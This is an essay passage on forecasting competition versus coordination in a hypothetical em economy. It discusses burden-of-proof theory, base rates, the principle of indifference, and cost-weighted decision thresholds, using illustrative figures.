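On forecasting sites, where people predict thousands of events, the share of questions that end in no change depends on which questions people ask. A monthly question about whether a certain president will resign, for example, will almost always end in "no". To find out whether forecasters expect too much change, researchers have to compare the probabilities forecasters gave with how often the events happened. Suppose forecasters gave each of 100 independent events a 20% chance and only 12 happened. If the forecasts were accurate, the number would typically vary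 by about four either side of 20, so a result of 12 would suggest a bias without proving it. Even a clear result would come mostly from questions about the next few months or years, in which institutions have little time to change.

### Forecasts of global agreement

A national rule can delay a technology in one country while the rest of the world continues. American utilities ordered their last reactor of the period in 1978, yet world nuclear capacity grew by 140% during the 1980s, according to edie. American companies had supplied 80% of the world's reactors before 1980. European and Japanese companies then built 45% of the new ones, according to Gielecki and Hewlett. Forecasters needed to understand American regulators to predict American capacity, but those regulators' decisions were a poor guide to world capacity. Similarly, a forecaster could be right that the United States will cap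 copying and still be wrong about the wage of contract lawyers elsewhere.

Forecasts of worldwide coordination are rarer and harder to score. Scott Alexander's estimate of about a 40% chance of a well-designed pause agreed by the United States and China is one of the few that could be checked fairly soon, but a single result would be little evidence of whether 40% was the right number. A pause would also be coordination on only one practice, and the two countries could keep competing in everything else.

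The forecasts of a world state cover much longer periods. Naroll gave even odds of one by 2200, while Taagepera's curve gives even odds only by about 3800. Treating each forecast as a constant yearly chance from its publication date gives about a 20% chance of a world state between now and 2100 for Naroll's and about 3% for Taagepera's. Taagepera would put it lower, because he thought a world state before 2600 was highly unlikely.

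No world state has formed since Taagepera published his estimate in 1997. The probability of that was 92% on Naroll's yearly rate and 99% on Taagepera's, so these three decades barely favour one rate over the other. The absence of a world state would have to continue for nearly 900 years to favour Taagepera's rate by ten to one.

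## Does either side carry the burden of proof?

The record of past forecasts provides too little evidence to show whether competition or coordination is more likely in the far future, so each side can still claim that the other has to prove its case. The idea that one side bears a burden of proof comes mostly from courts and formal debates, whose reasons for it may not apply to forecasts.

### Where burdens come from

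Most modern theories of the burden of proof start from Richard Whately's nineteenth-century textbook, *Elements of Rhetoric*. Whately defined a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a claim with a presumption in its favor stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that this doesn't make the claim probable, just as courts presume a prisoner innocent without supposing that most prisoners are.

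Whately also gave a presumption to every existing institution, because change isn't good in itself and whoever wants it should justify it. But he let this be cancelled by an opposite presumption that every restriction is in itself an evil, so those who want to keep one must show that it is necessary. Both sides of the dispute about ems could use these rules. One could say that governments already regulate lawyers, so anyone who expects them to stop must explain why. The other could say that no law yet limits the copying of ems, so a cap would be a new restriction.

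Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, complain that Whately offers only common sense for choosing between rival presumptions. His rules also concern what people ought to change, not what they will change. When Whately discussed future events, he wrote that people establish them by arguing from causes and examples, and did not mention presumption.

The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that rules about the burden of proof need an authority to set them, and that ordinary argument has none. Godden and Walton report that Sidgwick thought the only penalty for misplacing the burden was that a claim would go untested and a curious audience would stay unconvinced. Forecasting also has no authority to set such rules.

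Later theorists looked for rules that people could follow without a judge. In 1977 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished two burdens. Whoever first asserts something has to support it. Once one side has produced weighty enough evidence, the other has to reply, and this second burden can pass back and forth. So a modeller who asserts that contract lawyers will earn $2,501 must first explain how copying lowers wages. A critic must then answer, perhaps by describing a cap that governments could enforce, and the modeller must find a flaw in the cap.

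Rescher also allowed a presumption in favour of the usual course of things, and held that the most plausible of several rival claims has the presumption. This is little help when people disagree about whether competition or coordination is more plausible, because they would have to settle that before they could say which side has the presumption.

Douglas Walton treats a presumption as one speaker's request that another accept a proposition so that the discussion can move on. The other can refuse, but if they don't, the proposition binds both of them long enough for the first speaker to build an argument on it. Either can withdraw later by giving a good reason, such as new evidence. This describes fairly well what Hanson asks of his readers. To see what follows, they assume for the length of a book that copying is free, without agreeing that it will be.

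In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster say that people who argue about burdens often confuse the obligation to have evidence for a view with the obligation to provide it at a given point in a discussion. The obligation to provide evidence can fall on one side alone, because making everyone defend everything would waste time. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody needs to ask for evidence. But anyone who believes that competition is likelier than coordination, or the reverse, needs to have evidence for that belief even when it is someone else's turn to provide it.

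### Why a court needs a default

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore that makes the purpose of a burden of proof clear. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep the money. If M remains in doubt, M won't invest and B wins without having to argue, so the burden falls on A.

Courts are in M's position because they can't leave a case undecided. *Criminal Proof*, a paper on legal standards of proof, calls the law "thoroughly binary" because it treats each disputed fact as having either occurred or not. A judge who thinks a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty can't impose 60% of a sentence, so the law needs a rule for cases of doubt. Forecasters can report their doubt directly, for example by giving competition a probability of 60%.

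Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that uneven burdens suit activities in which something matters more than the truth. They describe a New Zealand court that dismissed a charge of possessing cannabis because the police had found the drug in the defendant's pocket during an illegal search. The court cared more about how the police behaved than about whether the man had the drug. They argue that when an inquiry aims at the truth, both sides should normally have to meet the same standard.

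Their example of what can go wrong is the debate over what causes stomach ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting that ulcers were linked to a bacterium. Most specialists blamed stomach acid and would give up that view only if the evidence against it was overwhelming. A trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

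An established theory may need less new argument than its rivals because its supporters have already done the work. Dare and Kingsbury think both sides in such a case have the same burden, and one has already met it. Nobody has done comparable work on the politics of an em economy, so neither regime has this advantage.

They accept that an uneven burden can sometimes help people find the truth. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because the taxpayers keep the records. Similarly, the person who built a model can easily rerun it with a cap on copying, while a critic may have to rebuild it from a written description. It is therefore reasonable to expect modellers to disclose how far their results depend on assuming competition or coordination, whichever they assume.

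The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford called the use of legal burdens outside the law a "hasty transference". *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends this use, partly because agreeing at the start on what each side must prove keeps a discussion from going back and forth forever. But such an agreement only determines which side wins the argument and doesn't provide the probability that a forecast needs.

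Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, measure an argument by how far it should change someone's probability for a claim. If that person must also choose what to do, they have to consider how good or bad each outcome would be. The burden of proof is then the minimum probability at which it makes sense to act on the claim, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

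### Simplicity, continuity and counting conditions

Either side could still look for something in its own regime that makes it the natural starting point.

Free copying is a simple assumption only in that it makes the wage easier to calculate, which limits how far supporters of competition can appeal to simplicity. Politically, one government with one rule is simpler than nearly two hundred states that make their own laws and react to each other's. Scientists have reason to prefer the simpler of two theories when both fit the same data, but nobody has data from an em economy.

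Both sides can appeal to continuity with the past. Suppose that a forecaster looks back over ten thousand years and asks in which centuries most of the world agreed to give up a profitable practice. Assume for simplicity that only the last century qualifies, because of agreements such as the one on CFCs. A traditional rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

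(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past cases and k is the number in which it happened. With a hundred centuries, the chance of such an agreement in the next one is 2/102, or about 2%. With only the last century, it is 2/3, or about 67%. The only difference is where the forecaster starts counting.

There are good objections to both starting points. The longer record comes mostly from centuries when worldwide agreement was impossible, and even then competition did not reach everyone. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

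The last century was unusual in other ways. Bostrom explains that average income could rise because people reproduce slowly and want fewer children than they could support. Neither has to be true of uploaded minds, so he warns against applying intuitions about the present to the future.

A forecaster must therefore decide which features of the past matter. If coordination depends mainly on communication, the last century is the better guide. If it depends on how fast a defector's population can grow, neither period is a good guide, because neither had anything like an em city that doubles every month.

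Supporters of competition as the default assumption can also argue that coordination requires more things to go right. States have to agree on a cap, detect hidden copies, punish cheats and keep doing so for a long time. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all four succeed is about 0.41.

But almost any outcome looks demanding if we list everything it requires and ignore the alternatives. There may be more than one way to coordinate. If a world government and a treaty each independently have a 0.41 chance of producing a cap, the chance that at least one does is about 0.65. If the same mistrust would defeat both, the chance could be as low as 0.41. Competition also has requirements, since it determines the future only if each of Assadi's three safeguards is missing or fails.

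The steps may also be easier in practice than they look. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of fishing licences. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system without any outside authority. Ems would be much harder to watch than fishing boats, but the example shows that one well-designed rule can meet several conditions.

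Assadi adds that to steer the world, people would need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of their decisions as well as being able to coordinate. A world government might, for example, cap copying at 20,000 and get a result that nobody wanted. This extra condition makes a chosen future less likely than coordination, without making coordination itself less likely.

### What follows from not knowing

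Someone who finds all these grounds weak may treat the regimes as equally likely. The principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes discussed in 1921, gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. With two regimes, competition gets a probability of 1/2.

The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Assadi's flowchart has four outcomes: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, a strong defensive advantage, or none of these. If all four are equally likely, the probability that competition decides the future is 1/4, because it does so only in the last case. A forecaster who gives even odds to each of the flowchart's three yes-or-no questions gets 1/8, because all three answers have to be "no". A forecaster could just as easily raise the number by dividing competition into rivalry among states,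 among firms and among families of ems.

The table shows what each division implies for contract lawyers. It uses the earlier invented figures, a 0.9 chance of wages below $10,000 under competition and a 0.2 chance otherwise.

| How the forecaster divides the possibilities | Chance of competition | Chance of low wages |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, or one of three kinds of competition | 3/4 | 0.73 |
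| Competition or coordination | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| Assadi's four outcomes | 1/4 | 0.38 |
| Three questions, each at even odds | 1/8 | 0.29 |

Low wages are more likely than not in the first two rows and less likely than not in the others, although the forecaster has the same information in every row. Even the third row is open to argument. If nobody can conquer the cities, no common rule binds anyone, so a modeller could count that outcome as competition too, and the chance of competition would be 1/2 again.

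Assigning equal odds is therefore a substantive claim, and anyone who makes it has to defend how they divided the possibilities. It is more honest to leave the question open, as Bostrom does when he declines to say whether selection will remove what people value.

A related mistake is to treat the other side's lack of proof as evidence against it. A modeller might say that nobody has shown how to enforce a cap on copying, so no cap will hold. Hahn and Oaksford explain when this kind of argument works. A proper test that finds no toxic effects is a good reason to think a drug is safe, because the test would probably have revealed any harm. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is much weaker, partly because nobody has a good test for ghosts.

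Suppose there is an even chance that a workable way to enforce a cap exists. If researchers had a 0.9 chance of finding it and have found nothing, the chance that there is none rises to about 0.91. If they had only a 0.1 chance of finding it, it rises to just 0.53. Few people have tried to design an enforceable cap for ems, so the second figure is probably closer to the truth. The lack of a proof that every cap would fail is also weak evidence for coordination, because few people have tried to find one.

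### Planning for the costlier mistake

Caution is a better reason to start from one regime, but only for someone who has to act. *In the Space of Reasonable Doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of a person who thinks it might rain. The same small chance of rain may justify carrying a light umbrella but not hauling heavy plants up to the roof to be watered, because the two actions have different thresholds.

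Suppose that a city has many human contract lawyers and is deciding whether to set up a fund to support them if their wages collapse. If it assumes coordination and gets competition, being unprepared costs it $90 million. If it assumes competition and gets coordination, the unnecessary fund costs it $10 million. Let p be the probability of competition. Planning for competition is the cheaper choice on average if

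10 × (1 − p) < 90 × p

which is true when p is greater than 0.1. In general, if wrongly assuming competition costs c and wrongly assuming coordination costs d, the threshold is

p* = c / (c + d)

If the city puts p, the probability of competition, at 0.2, it should set up the fund, because its expected loss is $8 million with the fund and $18 million without it. Yet the city thinks coordination is four times as likely as competition. An outsider who hears that the city is "assuming competition" can infer only that it puts p above 0.1.

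Wrongly assuming competition can also be the worse mistake. Suppose a state has to decide whether to keep to a treaty that caps copying. If it assumes competition, it starts copying lawyers, and if the others would have complied, it has wrecked a cap that was worth 90 to it. If it assumes coordination and the others defect, it starts copying a little late and loses 10. The threshold for defecting is now a 0.9 chance of competition, so a state that puts the chance at 0.8 should still keep to the treaty. But if the em economy grew as fast as Hanson expects, the state could lose far more than 90 by starting late, and caution would favour defecting.

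With p at 0.5 in both decisions, one person could consistently plan for competition as the city's treasurer and for coordination as the state's negotiator. The formula assumes that the choice doesn't change p, which is doubtful for the negotiator because others may prepare to defect if they see the state doing so.

The ulcer dispute shows that acting on a theory can require stronger evidence than believing it. Dare and Kingsbury cite a critic who notes that existing acid-reducing drugs healed about 95% of patients within weeks, and that the first widely used antibiotic for the bacterium had unpleasant side effects. So a doctor could have thought the bacterial theory was probably right and still have waited for stronger evidence before changing a prescription.

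These thresholds are only as reliable as the cost estimates behind them. Vorms and Hahn discuss the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of costs, it would allow conviction once the probability of guilt passed 10/11, or about 91%, but they warn that taking such a figure literally would seem highly arbitrary. The city's ratio of nine to one is no more certain. If the true ratio could be anywhere from three to thirty, the threshold could be from 0.25 to 0.03.

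Planners often have more than two choices. Suppose the city could pay $5 million for insurance that would fully cover the lawyers if their wages collapsed. Insurance would then be the cheapest choice whenever p was between about 0.06 and 0.5. At the city's estimate of 0.2, it would save $3 million on average compared with the fund, and the city would not have to assume either regime.
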